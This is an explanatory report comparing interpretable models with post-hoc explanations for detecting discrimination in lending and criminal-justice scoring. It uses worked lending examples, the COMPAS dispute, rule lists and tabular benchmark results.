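# Interpretable models versus post-hoc explanations for detecting discrimination

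## When does a model rely on a protected attribute?

Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or a visit from an inspector. These predictive models turn facts about a person (the inputs), such as income, age or number of past arrests, into a number (the score). The score estimates something nobody can observe yet, such as whether the person will repay a loan or turn up for trial. A lender, for example, sets a threshold and gives the loan to everyone whose score reaches it. A computer program usually finds the rule that leads from inputs to score by searching records of past cases (the training data) for a rule that comes close to reproducing a recorded outcome (the target).

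Anti-discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected attributes such as race, sex and disability. A model can depend on one of these attributes openly or through another input that stands in for it, and the people who buy, run or inspect the model often cannot tell whether it does. Researchers disagree about how to find out. Some want models for serious decisions to be simple enough to read, while others would keep a more complex model and explain it afterwards.

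### Black boxes, readable models and explanations

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot see. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives two reasons for this: the function may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or the owner may keep it secret. Neural networks, which pass the inputs through many layers of arithmetic, are the usual example of the first kind. An outsider can at least see which inputs go into a complicated model that is open to inspection, but may not even be able to submit a test case to a secret one, however simple its formula. Rudin classes COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, as a secret model. Judging from its documentation, people could probably follow it if the owner published it.

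An interpretable model is, in Rudin's phrase, "constrained in model form" so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. It might be a short list of if-then rules, a points system that a clerk can add up on paper, or a formula whose score can only rise as income rises. Rudin gives no general definition because what counts as interpretable depends on the field. Size also matters, since a deep decision tree, though nominally interpretable, can be complex enough to need its own explanation (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *From Explaining to Diagnosing*).

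A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Sometimes the method fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex model's outputs. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the behaviour of the model it explains.

Most explanations belong to one of three families. Feature-importance scores measure how much each input contributed to one output, or to the model's outputs overall. The best known, the Shapley value, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Methods in the second family compare individual cases to find differences between people that go with different decisions. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a small change to a person's data that would have changed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt for someone who was refused a loan.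 Methods in the third family examine the internal structure of a neural network. Researchers may train a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property such as sex from the network's internal values, or a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites those values as a few active features that people can try to label.

### Direct use and proxies in a lending example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group 1 and 500 in group 0. Group membership, G, is the protected attribute. 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in district 1 (Z = 1), and everyone else lives in district 0 (Z = 0). Income, I, is high (1) for half of the applicants and low (0) for the rest, and is unrelated to group or district.

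The lender has two models to choose from. Model A computes the score 3I − 2G, and Model B computes 3I − 2Z. Both approve anyone with a score of 2 or more.

| Applicants | Number in group 0 | Number in group 1 | Model A, group 0 | Model A, group 1 | Model B, either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, district 0 | 200 | 50 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| High income, district 1 | 50 | 200 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
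| Low income, district 0 | 200 | 50 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Low income, district 1 | 50 | 200 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Under Model A, only high-income members of group 0 reach 2, so the model approves 250 of the 500 people in group 0 (50%) and no one in group 1. Model B approves only high-income residents of district 0, who include 200 people from group 0 (40% of the group) and 50 from group 1 (10%). Each model approves 250 loans in total.

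Anyone who reads Model A's formula can see that belonging to group 1 lowers the output by two points. This is direct use of the protected attribute, meaning that changing only that input changes the output. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) expresses the same idea as a controlled direct effect, the change in the output when the protected attribute changes and every other input stays fixed. That effect is −2 for every applicant under Model A and zero under Model B.

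Model A's formula does not show the size of the harm, though. If the threshold is lowered from 2 to 1, the model approves every high-income applicant, or 50% of each group, while the two-point penalty stays in the score. The effect of direct use on people therefore depends on the threshold and the applicants as well as the formula.

A reader of Model B sees a penalty for living in district 1 and no mention of group. District is a proxy here, an input that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. The formula 3I − 2Z does not show this, so the reader has to know already that the two groups live in different places. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) makes this point formally by proving that if the background knowledge does not mention the protected attribute, no input counts as a proxy for it. A lender can see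 the gap between 40% and 10% only in the outcome figures, and only if it knows who belongs to which group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that lenders rarely observe protected attributes and usually estimate them, often from surnames and addresses.

The outcome figures are not enough by themselves either, because approval rates of 40% and 10% do not show which input produced them or whether the lender has a good reason to use it. The penalty for living in district 1 has some basis in risk only if people there default more often than people elsewhere with the same income. District is also an imprecise proxy for group. 50 high-income members of group 0 are denied loans because they live in district 1, while 50 members of group 1 avoid the penalty because they live elsewhere.

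### Why deleting the attribute leaves the proxies

An obvious remedy is to keep G out of the data, which prevents the model from using it directly. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes as the view that a system is fair if it does not explicitly use demographic information. But other data may still encode membership of a protected group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who call these "redundant encodings", and gives the example of a bank that holds no data on skin colour and predicts defaults from postcodes.

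Datasets vary a lot in how much the other inputs reveal about a protected attribute. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the remaining inputs. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Adult, a census dataset widely used in fairness research, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.93. For predicting race, it was 0.98 on a dataset about violent crime rates but only 0.69 on records of US defendants with COMPAS scores. Deleting race from the crime data therefore removes very little information about race, much less than deleting it from the defendants' records.

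Training then moves the weight of the deleted attribute onto whatever correlates with it. Grabowicz and colleagues show this with a made-up loan example. Past clerks set the interest rate as

y = β₀ − x₁ − z,

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z encodes race, with positive values for white applicants. Zip code, x₂, has a correlation r with z, and salary has none. A model that may use z learns the clerks' rule. Without z it learns

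ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂.

This happens because the best fit without access to z replaces z with an estimate, and when the variables are standardised, the best linear estimate from zip code is r·x₂. The new model therefore penalises people for their zip codes, which the clerks ignored, and the penalty grows the more closely zip code tracks race.

The same thing happens to Model A if we delete G and fit a linear model to its scores using only income and district. Group 1 makes up 80% of district 1 and 20% of district 0, so the best estimate of G is 0.2 + 0.6Z. Substituting this into 3I − 2G gives 3I − 0.4 − 1.2Z. High-income applicants now score 2.6 in district 0 and 1.4 in district 1. With the threshold still at 2, the lender approves the same people as Model B. Deleting G narrows the approval gap between the groups from 50 percentage points to 30, but it also replaces an obvious penalty on group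 1 with a penalty on district 1, and only someone who knows the area would recognise that this falls mostly on group 1.

In *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders found the effect in real data on young offenders in Catalonia. After they removed the input "foreign" and retrained the model, the suggested changes that would reverse a prediction included a change of national group more often for foreigners than for locals.

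Deleting the proxies too would require finding them first. Some are obvious. Sharma shows that in the Adult data, the relationship values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex. But several inputs can together reveal a protected attribute that none reveals alone, and a single input can be informative only at a rare value. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, simulated a marker that 1% of people carried. At the strongest setting, about 92% of carriers belonged to the protected group, against 20% of the whole population, but the correlation between marker and group was only 0.19 because correlation averages over everyone and so few people carried the marker.

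Sharma's own test looks for the most revealing value of an input and flags the input when the group's share among people with that value reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence that the tester demands. In the lending example π is 0.5, and group 1's share of district 1 is 0.8. With B = 3 the bar is 0.75 and the test flags district as a proxy; with B = 19 the bar is 0.95 and district passes. Sharma uses both levels in illustrations and leaves the choice to the organisation, so the test makes the judgement explicit without removing it.

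Deleting proxies also has a drawback, because many are useful for legitimate reasons. Sharma notes that credit scores differ between demographic groups, but lenders still treat them as acceptable inputs. Sharma also traces a narrower definition to the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Income would rarely qualify under that definition. This report uses a broader one, in which a proxy is any unprotected input that carries information about the group, so finding a proxy is a reason to investigate whether its use is justified.

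### Skewed targets and unequal societies

Unequal outcomes can also come from the target a model is trained to predict, because the target may misrepresent one group. For example, Ceccon and colleagues note that policing concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. A model trained on arrests to predict crime will therefore partly reflect where the police go.

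The same researchers tested how much such errors affect a model's predictions. They trained models without the protected attribute, after mislabelling some members of the disadvantaged group in the training data, and then tested the models on records with their original labels. In the Adult data, the task is to identify people who earn more than $50,000. With the original training labels, the model's rate of correctly identifying high earners was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, and to 55 when they relabelled all of them. In the defendants' records, the corresponding gap by race went from 17 points to 15, which was not a significant change. Proxies explain much of the difference between the two datasets. A model can learn to lower its estimates for one group in particular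 when the other inputs reveal who belongs to it. Otherwise, the false labels lower its estimates for both groups. Removing the strongest proxies from the Adult data one at a time weakened the effect.

In other cases the target is accurate but society is unequal. Suppose that in the lending example 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have a high income, and a model approves applicants on income alone. It will approve the two groups at those same rates, even if every income figure is correct and neither group nor district is among its inputs.

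Fahimi and colleagues build their analysis on this difference between a bias that the system produces and an inequality that it reflects, which they take from Lopez's *Bias does not equal bias* (2021). Lopez uses "socio-technical bias" for cases where structural inequality makes the data depart from reality, and "societal bias" for cases where the data correctly depict an unequal reality. Technical error, such as predicting today's job market from pre-pandemic data, is separate from both. The distinction affects the remedy, because an engineer can repair a distortion in the system but can't change who owns property by changing a credit model.

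Fahimi and colleagues discuss two invented cases in which an explanation lists a proxy for gender, and they treat only the first as a fault in the system. In that case, a company rejects a job applicant and lists an all-female college among its three main reasons. They trace this to training data full of men's CVs, which the company could correct by rebalancing the data. In the second case, a bank refuses a loan partly because the customer has no real estate loan. This is a proxy for gender because discrimination has left women with less property, but they regard it as a legitimate sign of financial reliability. The link to gender is obvious in the name of an all-female college, but a customer would have to know the history of property ownership to see it in the real estate loan.

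The distinction is hard to apply in practice, as Fahimi and colleagues concede. The CVs that make the hiring model look distorted also accurately record an industry that employed few women. Whether one calls that a fault in the data or a fact about society depends on what one thinks the data should represent. Someone has to ask how the records came about and what they were supposed to measure, because the model's formula and approval rates can't settle the question.

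### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law has its own categories for these situations, direct and indirect discrimination. The European Union's Racial Equality Directive, quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000), defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it is adequately justified, which Goethals and colleagues summarise as requiring that the use of the input be both necessary and proportionate.

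Model A is a clear candidate for direct discrimination. Model B applies the same rule to everyone, so a legal dispute would be about its effects and the lender's reasons for penalising district 1. Intent can complicate this. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes how companies might deliberately use a postcode to hide ethnic discrimination, which is called masking. It considers accidental discrimination by proxy more common and says that European law can usually treat it as indirect discrimination.

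The nearest American terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact, classify cases slightly differently. Sharma describes disparate treatment in lending as the use of demographic information or proxies for it, so Model B could count as disparate treatment along with Model A. The classification has become more important for American lenders since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

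## Why replace an explained black box with a simple model?

Model A and Model B are easy to tell apart because each formula fits on one line. A lender that uses a neural network, or a court that buys its scores from a company, has no such short formula to read and must rely on a post-hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for serious decisions people should replace the black box with an interpretable model instead of explaining it. Her argument covers many kinds of decision, including medical ones, but its main example is a dispute over racial bias in a score used by Florida courts.

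### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first argument is about fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the black box. A perfect match would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation to make the decisions. If the black box is still needed, its explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases.

Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. A defendant who receives one of its explanations can't tell whether that explanation is wrong, so in Rudin's view the defendant has no grounds for trusting either the explanation or the black box.

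A surrogate can mislead even when its outputs closely match the model's, because it may use different inputs. Rudin gives the example of models that predict recidivism (reoffending, usually measured by new arrests). Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could predict a model's outputs fairly well from race. Its explanation would then be that defendants scored badly because they are black, even though the model did not use race.

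Explained black boxes also cause practical problems. Someone who suspects a fault has to check two models, the black box and its explanation. A judge can't easily combine a black-box score with facts outside the data. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to allow for it without knowing how many points the defendant's age or past arrests have already added.

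A simple model can usually replace the black box with little or no loss of accuracy, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income rather than pixels or sound. The case for replacement depends on this, because if simple models predicted much worse, an imperfect explanation of the black box might be worth accepting.

### How a surrogate can point to the wrong input

The lending example shows how a surrogate can go wrong. Suppose the lender keeps Model B, 3I − 2Z, secret. An auditor obtains the scores and knows each applicant's income and group, but not their district. The auditor fits a linear surrogate to the scores. Without Z, the best the surrogate can do is estimate it from group. District 1 is home to 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, so the estimate is 0.2 + 0.6G, and the surrogate becomes

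3I − 2(0.2 + 0.6G) = 3I − 0.4 − 1.2G.

Group gets a coefficient of −1.2, even though it is not an input to Model B. Hiding district from the auditor moves district's weight onto group, the reverse of what happened when the lender deleted group.

With the threshold at 2, the two models make these decisions:

| Applicants | Number | Model B | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, group 0, district 0 | 200 | 3, approve | 2.6, approve |
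| High income, group 0, district 1 | 50 | 1, refuse | 2.6, approve |
| High income, group 1, district 0 | 50 | 3, approve | 1.4, refuse |
| High income, group 1, district 1 | 200 | 1, refuse | 1.4, refuse |
| Low income, everyone | 500 | refuse | refuse |

The surrogate and the lender's model agree on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, which is Rudin's 90%. Yet the surrogate approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1, just as Model A does, so the auditor would probably accuse the lender of using group directly. All 100 errors involve high-income people who live where most of their group does not. Only the model's decisions about these people could have shown that it was using district and not group.

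If the auditor obtains the district data and refits the surrogate, the result is 3I − 2Z, with no term for group. But auditors can only include inputs they know about and can get.

The −1.2 means that among applicants with the same income, members of group 1 score 1.2 points lower on average, which an auditor may well want to know. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and the surrogate is correct as a summary.

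### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, now equivant, built COMPAS, which uses a questionnaire and criminal records to give each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them to later arrests and published its findings in 2016.

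ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no results, to estimate the chance that a defendant got a medium or high score instead of a low one. The inputs included race, sex, age band, number of prior offences and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. Being black had a coefficient of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest, the estimated chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and about 26% if he is black. ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison.

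Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) objected in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that this regression was a surrogate for COMPAS and that its race coefficient did not show what COMPAS used. Their main evidence was how the scores changed with age. The COMPAS guide gives an equation in which the score for violent reoffending falls in a straight line with age. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no criminal history, should also lie on a straight line, but in the Broward data they lie on a curve. For the general score, they estimated a fall of 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, 0.032 a year from then until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

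The shape of the age curve matters because black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. If a regression gets the effect of age wrong, its coefficient for race can include part of that effect. Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the coefficients ProPublica published are for three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The objection still holds in a modified form. Both medians fall in the middle band, where the regression treats everyone as the same age, but on the estimated curve a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points more than a 33-year-old.

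The researchers then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error (root mean square) only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 with boosted decision trees, the most accurate of the four methods. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

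A small gain in accuracy can accompany a noticeable gap between groups. Adding a yes-or-no input that splits a sample in half lowers a linear model's mean squared error by about a quarter of the squared coefficient, and about half the defendants were black. If the linear model's gain came from separating black defendants from everyone else, it implies a gap of at least about 0.2 points, roughly the difference that four years of age makes for a young defendant. That gap would not prove that COMPAS uses race either. The researchers lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on drug use, and they suspected that both sets correlate strongly with race. Race could be a proxy for those answers, just as group was a proxy for district in the auditor's surrogate.

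According to equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments*, race is not used in any calculation behind the COMPAS score. But the questionnaire asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, and Rudin and colleagues regard such questions as direct proxies for socioeconomic status. Publishing the formula and its weights would show how much those answers affect the score. Without them, both ProPublica and its critics had to infer how COMPAS works from incomplete data.

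### The gap in error rates

ProPublica reached its other main finding without a surrogate, by comparing scores with what happened over the next two years and counting both medium and high scores as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk score among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
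| Low score among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk COMPAS score, a disparity that people can detect without knowing how COMPAS works.

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made a similar case using the company's three risk bands. In the high band, 73% of white and 75% of black defendants were arrested again. In the low band, the figures were 29% and 35%. The three researchers also criticized ProPublica for merging the medium and high bands and for testing the score on people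 awaiting trial, although Northpointe designed it for people on probation or parole.

Both sides' figures can be right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of a group with a new arrest. PPV is the share of people rated higher risk who have a new arrest. FPR is the share of people without a new arrest who are rated higher risk, and FNR is the share of people with a new arrest who are rated low risk. If PPV is 61% and FNR is 35% in both groups, but their arrest rates are 51% and 39%, the equation gives false positive rates of 43% and 27%. When arrest rates differ, a score with the same PPV for both groups must have unequal FPRs or unequal FNRs. Chouldechova found unequal error rates in COMPAS at every cut-off, including the higher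 one that some critics preferred.

The gap in error rates between black and white defendants is real, but it is not evidence that COMPAS uses race. Rudin and colleagues show this with a rule that uses only age, predicting an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, because more of the black defendants were young. The gap for COMPAS was about twice as large. They note that a simple model using age and prior offences has as large a gap as COMPAS.

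Whether the gap is unfair is a separate question. The arrest rates partly reflect where police patrol, so a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate the risk of crime in one of them. The rates are also less certain than they look, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in ProPublica's two-year follow-up files.

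### Learning a short list of rules

The readable alternative to COMPAS also comes from a learning algorithm. Most algorithms look for the model with the smallest error on the training data, sometimes with a penalty for complexity that still leaves it far too large to read. To get one that fits on a page, the designer first restricts the search to a readable form, such as lists of if-then rules, and then looks for the list f that minimises

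(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to justify its inclusion. Suppose the best list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong and the best list of four gets 33.5% wrong. Adding error and penalty gives 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 for the first and 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375 for the second, so the shorter list wins.

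The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Older methods add one condition at a time and prune the result, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) instead uses mathematical proofs to rule out large parts of the search and finds the best list there is. A user then knows that any remaining error comes from the data or the limits on the model's form, and not from a poor search. On the Broward data it took less than a minute and produced this list:

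1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule uses sex, a protected attribute, directly. The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age and record. Anyone can find this by reading one line. The formula for learning the list does not discourage it, since it counts only errors and rules. The designers could leave sex out of the data, and Rudin describes including it as optional.

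On the Broward data, the list has similar true and false positive and negative rates to COMPAS. Rudin contrasts its two or three inputs with the "130+ factors" of COMPAS, but the COMPAS risk scores use fewer. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 recorded items assess a person's needs, such as treatment. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137. The two counts may be compatible, because the formula combines a few subscales and each subscale draws on several answers.

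The difference affects Rudin's argument that longer forms are more likely to contain typing errors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 23% of forms with 26 entries and 3% of forms with three. Glenn Rodríguez, for example, was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form, and he could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score.

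It is uncertain how far the match in accuracy carries over to other places. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn against treating the COMPAS data as an ordinary benchmark without considering how the criminal justice system produced it.

### Points-based scores

A scoring system is another kind of readable model. It assigns a whole number of points to each of a few facts, and a table converts the total into a risk. Rudin reproduces one that predicts arrest within three years of release. People aged 18 to 24 at release get one point, people aged 40 or over lose one, and prior arrests add more. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

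An algorithm can learn such a scoring system in much the same way as it learns a rule list. It restricts each input's points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty of λ for every input with nonzero points. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression would be quicker, but Rudin reports that the results tend to be less accurate.

People have also written scoring systems by hand for about a century, and the early ones show how easy it can be to see discrimination in this kind of model. A parole score from 1928 added risk points for being a "recent immigrant", so anyone who read it could see without further analysis that it counted against immigrants.

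### Two proposals for policy

Rudin expects companies to keep selling black boxes, because a firm that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could calculate the predictions themselves. Firms also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should be hard to game in a harmful way, because anyone who raises their credit score should become a better credit risk by doing so.

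Rudin's stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Developers could receive a lump sum for a model they release to the public. Rudin concedes that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies away from areas where their models would help. The weaker proposal would let organisations introduce black boxes only if they also reported how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Organisations would therefore have to try such methods, and outsiders could judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the loss of clarity.

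Both proposals depend on a comparison of accuracy, and neither mentions discrimination. A simple model that passed the test could contain the same proxies as the black box it replaced. The ban would make these proxies easier to look for, but someone would still have to do so and decide whether their use was justified. Sellers would also have little reason to look hard for a simple alternative to their own product, so finding one would depend largely on whether outside researchers could get the data.

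### Does the argument hold for discrimination?

The premise about perfect fidelity applies to an explanation of the whole model. An investigator of discrimination may have a narrower question, such as whether the output changes when only the protected attribute changes. The investigator can answer it by running each case twice, with G = 0 and G = 1, and comparing the results. This gives an exact answer without reproducing the model. For example, Model A's difference of −2 does not show that the model gives three points for a high income.

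The same test works on a neural network, so complexity alone does not prevent us from identifying direct use exactly. But the test misses proxies, as Model B's perfect result shows. It also requires someone to run the model on altered cases, which outsiders could not do with COMPAS. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and probably not because it is complex, so the dispute over it is stronger evidence for publishing models than for simplifying them.

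An explanation with errors can also be useful if someone follows it up. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, accept that explanations are sometimes useful, for example when one reveals that a neural network was using the wrong part of an image. Similarly, a surrogate with a large coefficient on race gives an investigator a reason to demand the missing inputs or a direct test. ProPublica's regression was a reasonable lead of this kind, but it could not establish how COMPAS worked.

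Other critics question how much people learn from reading a model. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), points out that the weights of a linear model can change with the choice of inputs. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), argue that people can understand a rule completely and still not know whether it is justified. Much of the difficulty comes from correlated inputs. For example, a penalty on district replaced Model A's explicit penalty on group 1.

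The CORELS list has the same weakness. A reader can see at once that it uses sex, but it doesn't mention race. Black defendants in Broward County were younger and tended to have longer criminal records, so the list's rules flag a larger share of them. The list doesn't show how large that effect is. Measuring it requires outcome figures broken down by race, which a county could produce just as easily for a black box.

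Rudin and colleagues value the CORELS list because people can see what it computes and criticise it. For example, once their age-only rule showed that age alone produced a gap in error rates, people could argue about whether courts should count youth against a defendant, which is a more definite question than whether COMPAS is biased. A judge can also see what a readable score leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme, and how large an adjustment would be relative to the other factors. Rudin and colleagues do not claim that a readable model is automatically fair. In their 2020 reply to critics, they say that they do not recommend using the CORELS list and do not want decisions to rest only on age and criminal history.

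This answers the objection about justification better than the one about detection. A reader can use the list's rules to find out why it affects black defendants more, but would need information on defendants' race to discover that it does.

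## Do simple models lose accuracy, and are they fairer?

Rudin's case for replacing black boxes depends on simple models predicting about as well when the inputs are meaningful facts such as income or past arrests. The CORELS rule list matched COMPAS's accuracy, but only on data from one county. Researchers have since compared readable models with models much stronger than COMPAS on dozens of datasets. The strongest readable model is usually an additive model, which can follow the data more closely than a rule list or a points system.

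### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives the general form as

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a starting value and each f turns one input into a number of points. Model B, 3I − 2Z, is a very simple case. In a more flexible model, the curve for age might fall steeply up to 33 and then flatten, as it does in the COMPAS scores. Anyone can plot the curves, read off one value from each for a given applicant and add them up to get the score.

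The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns such curves from boosted decision trees. Boosting builds a long series of small trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. In ordinary boosted models, a single tree can split on several inputs, so the effect of debt may depend on income, age and job in ways spread over thousands of trees. Each tree in an EBM uses only one input, and training works through the inputs in turn. All the trees for income then add up to one income curve.

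This restriction reduces accuracy when inputs matter mainly in combination. Suppose debt makes default more likely only for people with low incomes. A single debt curve applies the same effect at every income, so it overstates the risk that debt adds for rich borrowers and understates it for poor ones. An EBM can add terms for a few pairs of inputs, each shown as a grid of values, but it normally leaves out larger combinations.

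If sex is an input, an EBM shows exactly how many points sex adds or subtracts, but its curve for district, like Model B's formula, does not show who lives in each district.

### The size of the accuracy gap

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It measured AUC for yes-or-no tasks. In lending, an AUC of 0.865 means that if 1,000 random defaulters are each paired with a random person who repaid, the model rates the defaulter as riskier in about 865 of the pairs.

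The table below shows their results for seven tasks. The boosted-tree column gives the best result from three widely used programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. It predicts new cases using labelled past cases as context, with no further training.

| Task | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted trees | TabICL |
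|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious late payment on a loan | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit applications | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
| Home equity credit lines | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Worker looking for a new job | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Driver accepting a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| Approval of a staff access request | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.854 |

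On the four credit tasks, the EBM trails the best boosted trees by at most 0.009. The largest gap is on the German data, where scores vary by about 0.02 from one test split to another. The linear model does noticeably worse on the credit card task, correctly ordering 40 fewer pairs per thousand than boosted trees. Simple models can therefore lose quite different amounts of accuracy, and a lender that tries only a linear one may give up on readable models too early.

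The EBM loses about 0.04 on each of the last two tasks, and on access requests even the linear model beats it. The inputs for access requests are mostly codes for managers, departments and roles, which are less like the meaningful facts Rudin has in mind. The gap can be larger in physical measurement. For predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section, the EBM's typical error is 1.94 decibels, against 1.33 for CatBoost and 1.07 for a foundation model called TabPFNv2.

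The EBM scores come from averaging at least eight fitted models, so a lender that wants a single set of curves might do slightly worse.

Foundation models have also improved since 2025. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the TabArena leaderboard, which ranks 99 entries by Elo, a rating system in which a model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of comparisons. The best entry, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957 points. LightGBM has 1,411, the EBM 1,254 and the linear model 988. These ratings imply that LightGBM should beat the EBM in about 71% of comparisons, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it in about 98%.

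Elo counts wins regardless of size, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. The leaderboard also includes the gap between each model and the best method, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's, averaged over the datasets. The gap is 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM, 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular and 33.8% for the linear model. On average, the EBM is close to boosted trees and well behind the newest foundation models. That average includes tasks like the wing noise, so it does not show how much the newest models would reduce error on credit data.

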